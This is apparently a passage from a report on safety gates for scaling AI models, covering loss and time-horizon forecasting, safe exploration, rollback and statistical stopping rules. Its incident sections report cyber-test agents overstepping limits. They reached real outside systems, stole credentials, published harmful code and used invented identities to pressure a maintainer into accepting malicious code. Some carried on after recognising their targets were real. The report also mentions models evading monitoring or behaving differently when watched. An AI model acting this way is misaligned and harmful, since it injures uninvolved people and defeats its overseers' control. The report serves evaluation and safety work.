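Even the date at which loss will reach a given value has been unpredictable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken until about 2030. The next drop, from 0.76 to 0.70, would take nearly three years at the old rate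 but less than five months at the new one.

This is consistent with the successful forecast of GPT-4's loss, because OpenAI already knew the methods and compute it would use for that run. Forecasting by date also requires predicting when the company will buy more computers and when its researchers will find better methods.

The next forecast depends on why the line bent. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing research, though he says AI has already contributed to the design of the most recent models. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration could come from OpenAI working through a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used the spare computing power it had built up. If gw is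 right, the line should flatten once the backlog is gone, but it could get steeper if AI is increasingly designing the next model. There are few models after the break, and any of these explanations could have produced their results.

Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. thezvi thinks a measurement artefact is unlikely but possible.

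### Whether loss could set a shared limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. His example is a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This would in effect be an industry-wide gate, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

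Loss is attractive because it stays informative after models have mastered other tests. By about GPT-4, models had mastered most benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it would make little sense to run today's benchmarks on GPT-2. Using loss also doesn't require guessing which ability will be dangerous, whereas an alert level on a cyber test can't catch a new ability in a field nobody thought to test.

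Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different data, so their loss values are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Loss per token is hard to compare between models whose tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are different. If one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss per token, or log-perplexity, of 0.90, the total loss is 225. If another company's tokenizer cuts the same file into 225 longer tokens and its model has the same total loss, the two models predict the file equally well, but the second has a log-perplexity of 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting loss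 this way. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models because it used the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few other developers are in that position, and if OpenAI shared its test data widely, the code would probably end up in somebody's training set.

It is hard to say how large a step is because the floor on loss is unknown. If no model could get below 0.60, a model with a loss of 0.76 has 0.16 left to remove, and reaching 0.70 would remove more than a third of that. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes 13% of what is left. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor, so evenly spaced limits would become more dangerous as models improved.

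A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, warns on mathematical grounds against choosing models by perplexity alone, because the model with lower perplexity may not be the more accurate one. In a simple example, two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 49%, so it gets every question wrong, with a loss of 0.71. The second gives the right answer a probability of 90% on seven questions out of ten and only 1% on the other three. It gets 70% right, but its three confident mistakes raise its average loss to about 1.46. Real models won't differ this neatly, but a developer who chose between these two by loss would pick the less accurate one.

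The most serious objection to using loss as a gate is that it doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in the company's official reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

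These differences are large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a similar index and gives o1 almost the same score, found that models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals more than two and a half years of progress. GPT-4.5 also disappointed when OpenAI released it in February 2025. An Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

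OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. As thezvi observes, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, the length of software tasks that OpenAI's best model could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from roughly four minutes to six hours.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining wouldn't restrict. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways, and Anthropic says flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's general ability, its ability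 to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A general index can be imprecise. Epoch's interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3. The best scores rose by about 13 points between September 2024 and August 2025, so that interval spans more than four months of progress. Still, an index of finished models would have shown the change from GPT-4o to o1, which loss did not.

Kaplan and Pachocki work for rival companies, but they agree on the main limitation. A large drop in loss is a good reason to run more tests before going on, even if nobody can say which ability to expect, but an unchanged loss doesn't justify skipping them.

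### How well a trend in task length predicted the next model

METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t grows:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take people a few seconds to research problems that take experts eight hours. No single benchmark could measure GPT-2's ability and still be difficult for the models of 2025. The common scale makes it possible to fit a trend over a long period, whereas a trend fitted to one benchmark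 ends when models master it.

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's chart shows that GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The task length rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025.

An evaluator could have used this series to make a forecast in January 2026. METR had just put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and published doubling times for three periods. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about a week later, 73 days after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of d days, the forecast is

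320 × 2^(73/d) minutes.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours |

METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. All three forecasts were too low, and the one based on the longest record was the furthest off. An increase from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days implies a doubling about every two months.

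The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because only the Opus 4.6 figure includes METR's March correction to its statistical method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by the full 20%, the forecasts would drop to 7.5, 6.3 and 5.5 hours, and their error would be larger.

However, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and few were left that could show the limit of its ability. All three forecasts fall inside that interval. If we treat the 320 minutes as exact, the bottom of the interval is consistent with no improvement and the top with a doubling every 20 days. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". An evaluator can't determine from one result like this which trend to use next time.

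Suppose an evaluator has set a capability threshold at a horizon of 100 hours, and the horizon doubles every 89 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, models will reach the threshold in about nine months. If it is 66 hours, they will reach it in 53 days. A cautious evaluator has to plan for 53 days, so the imprecise measurement reduces the safety buffer by about seven months. A more precise test would help this evaluator far more than a better estimate of the trend.

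METR's newer measurements are even harder to use. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours, and its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. Its measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted with one another.

Some critics doubt that the chart measures anything useful. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that a program can score every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical programmers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. If they were slow only on the long tasks, which fewer people are likely to have the time or skill to attempt, the trend would be wrong too.

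Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard. With a β of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 95% horizon of 38 minutes. This is a serious objection to using the chart to predict when AI will replace programmers, but it matters less for a dangerous ability, because an attacker who can try again may need to succeed only once. On the same curve, the model would complete 5% of tasks that take 228 hours, although these are so much longer than METR's tasks that the estimate is unreliable.

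### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The AI Security Institute's cyber trend failed sooner than METR's. Within three months, the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months. The two rates give similar forecasts over short periods. Compared with the slower rate, the faster one predicts tasks 6% longer after one month, 20% longer after three months, and twice as long after a year.

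On these numbers, three months looks like a reasonable distance to forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both rates. A forecast for those models would have been too low however recently the evaluator had fitted the line. Because a trend in dates averages over many models, the particular model being assessed at a gate may be well above the line.

Human forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for the multiple-choice test MMLU, though too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist manipulated pictures.

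A more recent miss concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. METR found that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's upper figure equals the bottom of METR's interval, so he may have been only slightly wrong. Still, METR's central estimate was well above what these people, who study the question full time, had expected.

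*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, gives evidence against responding to these cases by simply raising every forecast. From June to October 2026, the length of research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest, or than *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, had implied. Naam thinks this is because a benchmark needs tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

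In the same year, models beat the trend on benchmark tasks and fell short of it in ordinary work. An attack on a cyber range resembles the benchmark tasks because the model either reaches the target or doesn't. An attack on a real company, with alert staff and undocumented systems, may be more like the work at OpenAI. Evaluators should therefore forecast the result of the test they are about to run and estimate the risk outside the laboratory separately. If they have to use the benchmark trend for both, they will more likely overstate the real danger than understate it, which is the safer mistake.

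### Which forecasts can support a gate

The distances below are judgements based on the forecasts discussed so far. A developer with a long record of accurate intervals could reasonably trust its predictions over longer distances.

| Forecast | How far to trust it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss, with unchanged training methods | 1,000 times the compute or more | Checking that a run is going as planned |
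| Score during reinforcement learning, on the kind of problem being trained | About twice the compute | Continuing the run, with a buffer |
| Score on a test that weaker models sometimes pass | One step of 2x to 4x | Taking that step, with a buffer |
| Time horizon or cyber trend by date | One to three months | Deciding when to test again |
| Loss by date | Not past a change in methods or spending | Rough planning |
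| An ability no earlier model has shown | No distance | Nothing |

A step of 2x to 4x keeps evaluators close to results they have already seen, but they still need a few successful forecasts on the same test before they rely on the next one. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores is weak evidence for taking much larger steps, because it left out the hard problems that small models never solve, where unpredicted jumps are most likely.

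The last row matters most for safety because evaluators are looking for new dangerous abilities. They can shorten the list of such abilities by measuring very low success rates or splitting tasks into smaller parts, but only for tasks somebody has thought of. For the remaining abilities, accurate forecasts on other tests are little evidence of the chance p that the next step goes badly. If evaluators can't honestly put p below 5%, and they accept an expected harm of at most c, the harm they couldn't reverse must be no more than 20c. A step that could do more harm than that has to wait until they can contain or undo it.

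## Checking that a step can be undone

When evaluators can't forecast a step's effects well, they depend on being able to undo it. Robotics researchers call this problem safe exploration, and they study how a machine can learn about an unfamiliar environment without doing lasting damage. In their theory, the machine may enter a new state (a place, a speed or a control setting) only if it predicts that the state is safe and that it has a safe way back.

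### Knowing the way back

Many learning algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually correct every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them properly. A beginner with a model helicopter is more careful, and starts by lifting it just off the ground and putting it down again, then for a long time stays low enough that switching off the motor would still land it safely.

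Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the chance of getting home. Suppose an operator may recall the learner at any moment. An exploration plan is safe at level δ if

P(return to the starting state after a recall) ≥ δ.

The learner has to calculate this probability for a single return plan, averaged over all the environments it might be in. In one of the paper's examples, there is certainly a way back from a state, but it is equally likely to be either of two routes. Entering the state is unsafe because the learner doesn't know which route to take. A developer that keeps two kinds of backup but has never tried to restore from either is in a similar position.

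In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) turn this idea into three conditions. The learner must predict that the new state is safe, be able to reach it from states it already trusts, and be able to return through states it has judged safe. They simulated a rover on a map of real Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. When the rover checked only that slopes were safe, it soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. When it checked only for a way back, it assumed it could drive anywhere, crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. With all three conditions, it explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

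Evaluators can make both of the rover's mistakes. They can rely on a forecast that stays below the alert level and have no way back if the forecast is wrong, or they can take a saved checkpoint as evidence that the next step will go well.

### How the safe region grows

The learner begins with at least one state that it knows is safe, and uses measurements there to certify its neighbours. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this principle. They tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen setting could cause pain. The learner can certify a new setting if

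m − K·d ≥ h,

where m is the safety margin at a setting it has measured, d is the distance to the new setting, K is the most the margin can change per unit of distance, and h is the required margin.

Suppose the measured margin is 0.6, the required margin is 0.2 and K is 0.1 per unit. The learner has 0.4 to spare and can lose at most 0.1 with each unit, so it can certify the next four units. If it then measures the margin at the edge of the certified region and repeats the calculation, the region might grow like this:

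| Measured at | Margin | Further units certified | Safe region ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |

The learner has to stop at 8. There may be another safe region starting at 12, but the learner can't reach it without crossing values it can't certify as safe. Measurement error also shortens the steps. If the first reading could be 0.1 too high, the learner has a margin of only 0.3 and can certify three units instead of four.

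If K is 0.4, the learner can certify only one unit from the start. After that step, any drop in the margin would leave it unable to certify another whole unit. The worst case is a learner that assumes K is 0.1 when it is 0.4. It takes the four-unit step, and the margin could fall from 0.6 to −1.0.

The formula for the largest safe training step, used earlier to size the safety buffer, follows the same rule, with the growth in score per doubling of compute in place of K.

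### Why the guarantee does not carry over to AI

Nobody knows K for an AI system, and for some steps it isn't clear how to measure distance. Evaluators can count doublings of compute, but they have no unit for the distance between a model with a web browser and the same model without one. The margin may also jump if a dangerous ability emerges suddenly. Turchetta and colleagues note that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

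The largest change evaluators have seen so far gives only a lower bound on K. If the margin fell by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.08 over the last three units, K is at least 0.1, but the margin could still fall by 0.4 over the next unit.

Even in robotics, engineers have trouble with this constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms they knew of had replaced the error bounds in the proof with a rule of thumb. This voids the guarantee, and in their numerical experiments it could lead to safety violations. They propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on K and a limit on measurement error, and suggest deriving K from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that in practice both numbers are unknown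 and K is hard to estimate. An engineer tuning a robot arm can at least start from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much a language model's hacking ability can rise with more training.

AI evaluators can still copy the procedure by starting from a set-up they know is safe, measuring before going further, and checking, separately from the forecast, that they can return to it. But they can't claim the mathematical guarantee, so they should choose steps whose worst outcome they could accept if their estimate of K is badly wrong.

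### What a developer can take back

In an AI test, some consequences stay inside systems that the developer controls and others don't.

| Event | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A training run goes wrong | Halt it and restore an earlier checkpoint | Lost time and money |
| An agent wrecks an isolated test machine | Wipe the machine | Nothing |
| Testers or users have too much access | Withdraw the access | Anything they have copied or learned |
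| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Protect the next model better | Copies that others can run and retrain |
| An agent acts on another organisation's systems | Stop the agent and warn the owner | Copied data, and damage the owner has to repair |
| A model discloses hazardous knowledge | Block further answers | What the reader now knows |

Even a planned return can fail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built a system that upgrades the skills of a simulated robot in stages and goes back to the old version if the new one starts to misbehave. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Let p be the chance that a step goes badly, ρ the chance that the return works, and H the harm if it doesn't. The expected harm is then

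p(1 − ρ)H.

If p is 5% and H is 100, the expected harm is 5 without a rollback and 1 with a rollback that works 80% of the time. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a rollback that works 98% of the time. The robot's 80% is weak evidence about language models, but it is a good reason to rehearse a rollback before relying on it. For published weights, ρ is zero, so evaluators can reduce the expected harm only by making the event less likely.

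Some harm can be repaired only by the victim. If an agent steals a company's passwords, the company can change them in a few minutes, but only once it knows about the theft. For this kind of harm, it matters more that the evaluators notice and tell the victim quickly than that the evaluators have good backups.

### Test settings in order of what evaluators can undo

Settings that are easier to reset are usually somewhat less realistic. The four settings below run from most to least reversible.

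| Setting | What evaluators can undo | What it fails to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Everything except what readers learn from the answers | Whether the model can act on its knowledge |
| Simulated tools | Everything, by restarting the simulation | How the model handles real software |
| Isolated network | Everything on the test machines, if the isolation holds | What the model could do with the internet or against people |
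| Supervised live access | Only what stays on their own machines | What the model would do unsupervised, and rare behaviour |

A question set tests knowledge. A model might correctly explain how to attack a server but fail to do it because the third command returns an unexpected error. A model might also do better in practice than on the questions, since an agent can try something, see what happens and adjust.

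With simulated tools, the model issues commands and a program generates the responses. This tests whether the model can plan a long series of actions. But the simulation can respond correctly only to actions its designers anticipated, so an attack they didn't think of may fail in the simulation even though it would work on a real machine.

An isolated network contains real machines and software but has no route to the outside. Testing in one is much closer to a real attack, and the cyber ranges described earlier can run this way. But a human attacker would look things up, download tools and perhaps trick an employee into giving away a password. A model without internet access can do little of this, so its score may understate the danger. Evaluators can partly make up for this by copying useful tools and documentation into the network beforehand.

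Supervised live access restores most of the missing realism, and it is the only setting where a mistake immediately reaches outsiders. But supervisors who block every risky action don't learn what would have followed, and a few dozen supervised runs will probably miss behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand runs.

Qin and colleagues used an intermediate setting, shadow deployment, in which the new version runs alongside the old one without replacing it. It revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that sandbox tests alone did not show. Evaluators could do something similar with an agent by recording the actions it proposes on live systems without carrying them out. This works best for the first action, because after that someone has to invent the system's response to an action that never happened.

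### Anthropic's isolated tests that were not isolated

Evaluators can also be wrong about which setting they are using. Anthropic began its review of cyber evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations in six of the roughly 141,000 runs. That is about one run in 23,500, twice the rate given earlier, because the earlier rate counted each incident as a single run.

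The models were supposed to be attacking fictional companies on machines without an internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, left the machines connected. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

The network was supposed to be isolated, and almost everything done in an isolated network can be undone. Anthropic therefore ran the models without the monitoring and misuse filters that protect its public versions, to measure their full ability. As the company says, this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Once the isolation failed, few other safeguards kept the models from reaching other people's computers.

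The models' own restraint might have helped, but the same mistake weakened it. They had been told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of test set-ups, and a correctly informed model attacks a real system in 5% of those cases. The chance of an attack is then 0.05%. If a misinformed model attacks in 50% of those cases, the chance is 0.5%. An evaluator who multiplied 1% by 5% would have underestimated the risk tenfold by treating isolation and restraint as independent safeguards when both depended on the same assumption.

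The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Evaluators therefore can't count on a model to stop itself. Anthropic sees some grounds for optimism in the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

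The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. By the time it published its account, it had managed to contact two organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, the model took login credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model put harmful code on a public software registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The victims could have repaired part of this harm quickly if they had known. They may have lost as much as three months because the evaluators thought there was nothing to look for.

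### AISI's live runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

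In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. AISI says this doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

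No agent broke out of AISI's test machines or attacked its other systems. In that sense the containment worked, but it didn't protect the people the agents could reach over the open connection. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Judging whether a step can be undone partly means predicting what the model can and will do, so evaluators have to reassess it when the model changes.

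AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Wiping the test machines between runs therefore did not restore the starting conditions, so the later runs were not independent measurements. AISI had to work with GitHub, where much of this happened, to clean up.

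AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Some of them did not know that they were the last safeguard in an experiment run by someone else.

In September, AISI reported similar behaviour in simulations, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. So evaluators can measure at least some of this behaviour without exposing anyone to it. The simulated rates may differ from real ones, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may act more recklessly than it would online, or behave better if it thinks someone is watching.

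### Questions to answer before a step

Evaluators should write down their answers to the following questions before they approve a step.

1. What could the model change beyond the machines the evaluators control? If the answer is "nothing", someone should have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment since its last change.
2. Has anyone rehearsed the return to the previous state, and how long did it take?
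3. How long could harm continue before anyone noticed? It was three days at AISI and up to three months at Anthropic.
4. Which safeguards would fail together if one assumption were false?
5. Did the people who accepted the risk have this model in mind, or an earlier and weaker one?
6. Could a more reversible setting answer the same question well enough?
7. Who outside the laboratory would bear a loss that nobody can reverse?

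Evaluators are most likely to neglect the last question, because they benefit from the test while the harm may fall on somebody else. The three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not agreed to take part, and neither had the open-source developer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive. Evaluators can identify some of the people at risk in advance, such as the operators of sites an agent is likely to visit, and ask their permission or at least agree with them whom to call. If evaluators can't say who might be harmed, nobody can consent or watch for damage. In that case, evaluators should accept a much smaller expected harm than they would for themselves, and someone with no stake in the result should set the limit.

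## Choosing a statistical rule for when to stop testing

Every run of a dangerous test carries some risk, so evaluators have good reason to stop as soon as they know enough. But luck affects every result, and those who stop whenever the results look convincing will often stop on a lucky or unlucky streak. A stopping rule, written before the first run, sets how much evidence is enough.

### Why repeated looks mislead

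Suppose evaluators compare a new checkpoint with an old one that is equally capable. They plan 100 runs of each and will report a difference if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they check only at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they also check after 20, 40, 60 and 80 runs of each and stop at the first result that meets the threshold, the chance is about 14%.

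| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. The rate here is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks. It still rises with each additional look, and with no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

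A developer who wants to release a model has the opposite temptation, to keep adding runs until a worrying result fades. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of agents, warns that the usual certificates are no longer valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. To make such practices visible in model reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, asks developers to report the number of runs, the uncertainty, what results would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

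### Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. They first choose a success rate they could accept, p₀, and one they could not, p₁. After each trial they calculate how many times as likely the result is under p₁ as under p₀, and add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. They stop when the total crosses an upper or lower limit.

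Take a dangerous task with an acceptable success rate of 5% and an unacceptable rate of 20%. The evaluators allow a 5% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 10% chance of a miss (β). Then

- each success adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386
- each failure subtracts 0.172, because ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.172
- the upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 18 = 2.89
- the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25.

Two straight successes bring the total to 2.77, just short of the upper limit. A third brings it to 4.16, so the evaluators stop and treat the model as dangerous. Thirteen straight failures bring the total to −2.23, and the evaluators clear the model after the fourteenth. One success cancels about eight failures, so a model that succeeds once early needs 22 failures to be cleared.

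A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates would take 38 trials, with five successes counting as dangerous. Wald's test takes about 24 on average if the true rate is 5% and about 21 if it is 20%. It's slowest when the true rate is in between. At 11% it takes about 34 trials on average and sometimes far more, so evaluators need a cap on the number of trials. They should decide beforehand that a model that reaches the cap has not been cleared.

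*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to agents that a developer has changed. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to check that an agent still passes 90% of the time, if a fall to 80% would be unacceptable. The paper reports that Wald's test needs about 52 trials on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks too low, since Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in either case, but 54 is still about half the number a fixed test needs.

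### Which mistake is worse

The 5% and 10% error rates in the example follow a convention from medical research, where researchers accept a higher risk of overlooking a good drug than of putting a useless one on the market. In a danger test, a positive result means the model is dangerous, so the same convention allows a higher risk of missing a dangerous model than of raising a false alarm. A miss is the worse mistake because evaluators then give a dangerous model more tools or wider access, while a false alarm adds some days of testing.

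Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the expected harm, counted in false alarms, is

0.1 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.05.

With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 1%, it is 0.19. The limits become 2.29 and −4.50, so two straight successes stop the test and 27 straight failures clear the model. The thirteen extra runs are well worth it on a sealed machine. On a live network, each extra run also puts outsiders at risk, and evaluators would have to account for that.

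### When trials are not independent

Wald's arithmetic assumes that each trial has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Suppose a model always succeeds with one prompt in five and never with the other four, giving it an unacceptable overall success rate of 20%. Evaluators who pick a new prompt at random for each trial will clear the model no more often than they planned. If they pick one prompt at random and repeat it, they will clear the model 80% of the time, because they learn little more from fourteen failures with the same prompt than from one.

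Repeating a few tasks many times causes a milder version of this problem. If evaluators make m attempts at each task and attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the hundred attempts are worth about 18. More tasks usually help more than more attempts.

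Trials can also affect one another directly. In AISI's live runs, agents found and used the accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that runs from clean starts did not accurately predict what agents did in a shared workspace.

Their paper also describes a way to reduce the number of new runs needed when a developer changes the software that blocks an agent's risky actions. The evaluators replay the old logs, find the runs in which the new rule would have acted differently, and restart only those from saved states. In a test on an isolated machine, a log of 7,200 runs was insufficient to determine whether either of two new rules was safe enough. Restarting the affected runs led to the same decisions as live testing, with half as many calls to the agent. For independent runs, Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum number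 of reruns needed to certify a given level of harm.

### Looking in batches

A run on a cyber range can take many hours, so evaluators may start twenty at once and look at the results together. Group-sequential designs, which statisticians developed for drug trials, fix the number of looks in advance and make each one stricter so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. (The 3+3 rule for raising drug doses also works in batches, but they are too small to control the errors well.) Stuart Pocock's design from 1977 sets the same bar at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's, from 1979, sets a very high bar early on and relaxes it later. With five looks, evaluators stop if chance alone would produce so large a difference less often than this:

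| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design is more likely to stop early, but if the test reaches the fifth look, a result at the 3% level doesn't count. To keep the miss rate at 10%, evaluators using Pocock's design must plan about 20% more runs than for a single-look test, compared with only about 3% more for O'Brien and Fleming's.

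Pocock's design suits tests where each further batch is hazardous, because stopping early is then especially valuable. O'Brien and Fleming's is better for comparing two checkpoints on a sealed machine, where the evaluators expect to finish the test and want to stop early only if a result is extreme. The percentages in the table rely on an approximation that works for large samples. With ten runs and two or three successes, evaluators should calculate exact probabilities instead.

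### Rules that allow stopping at any time

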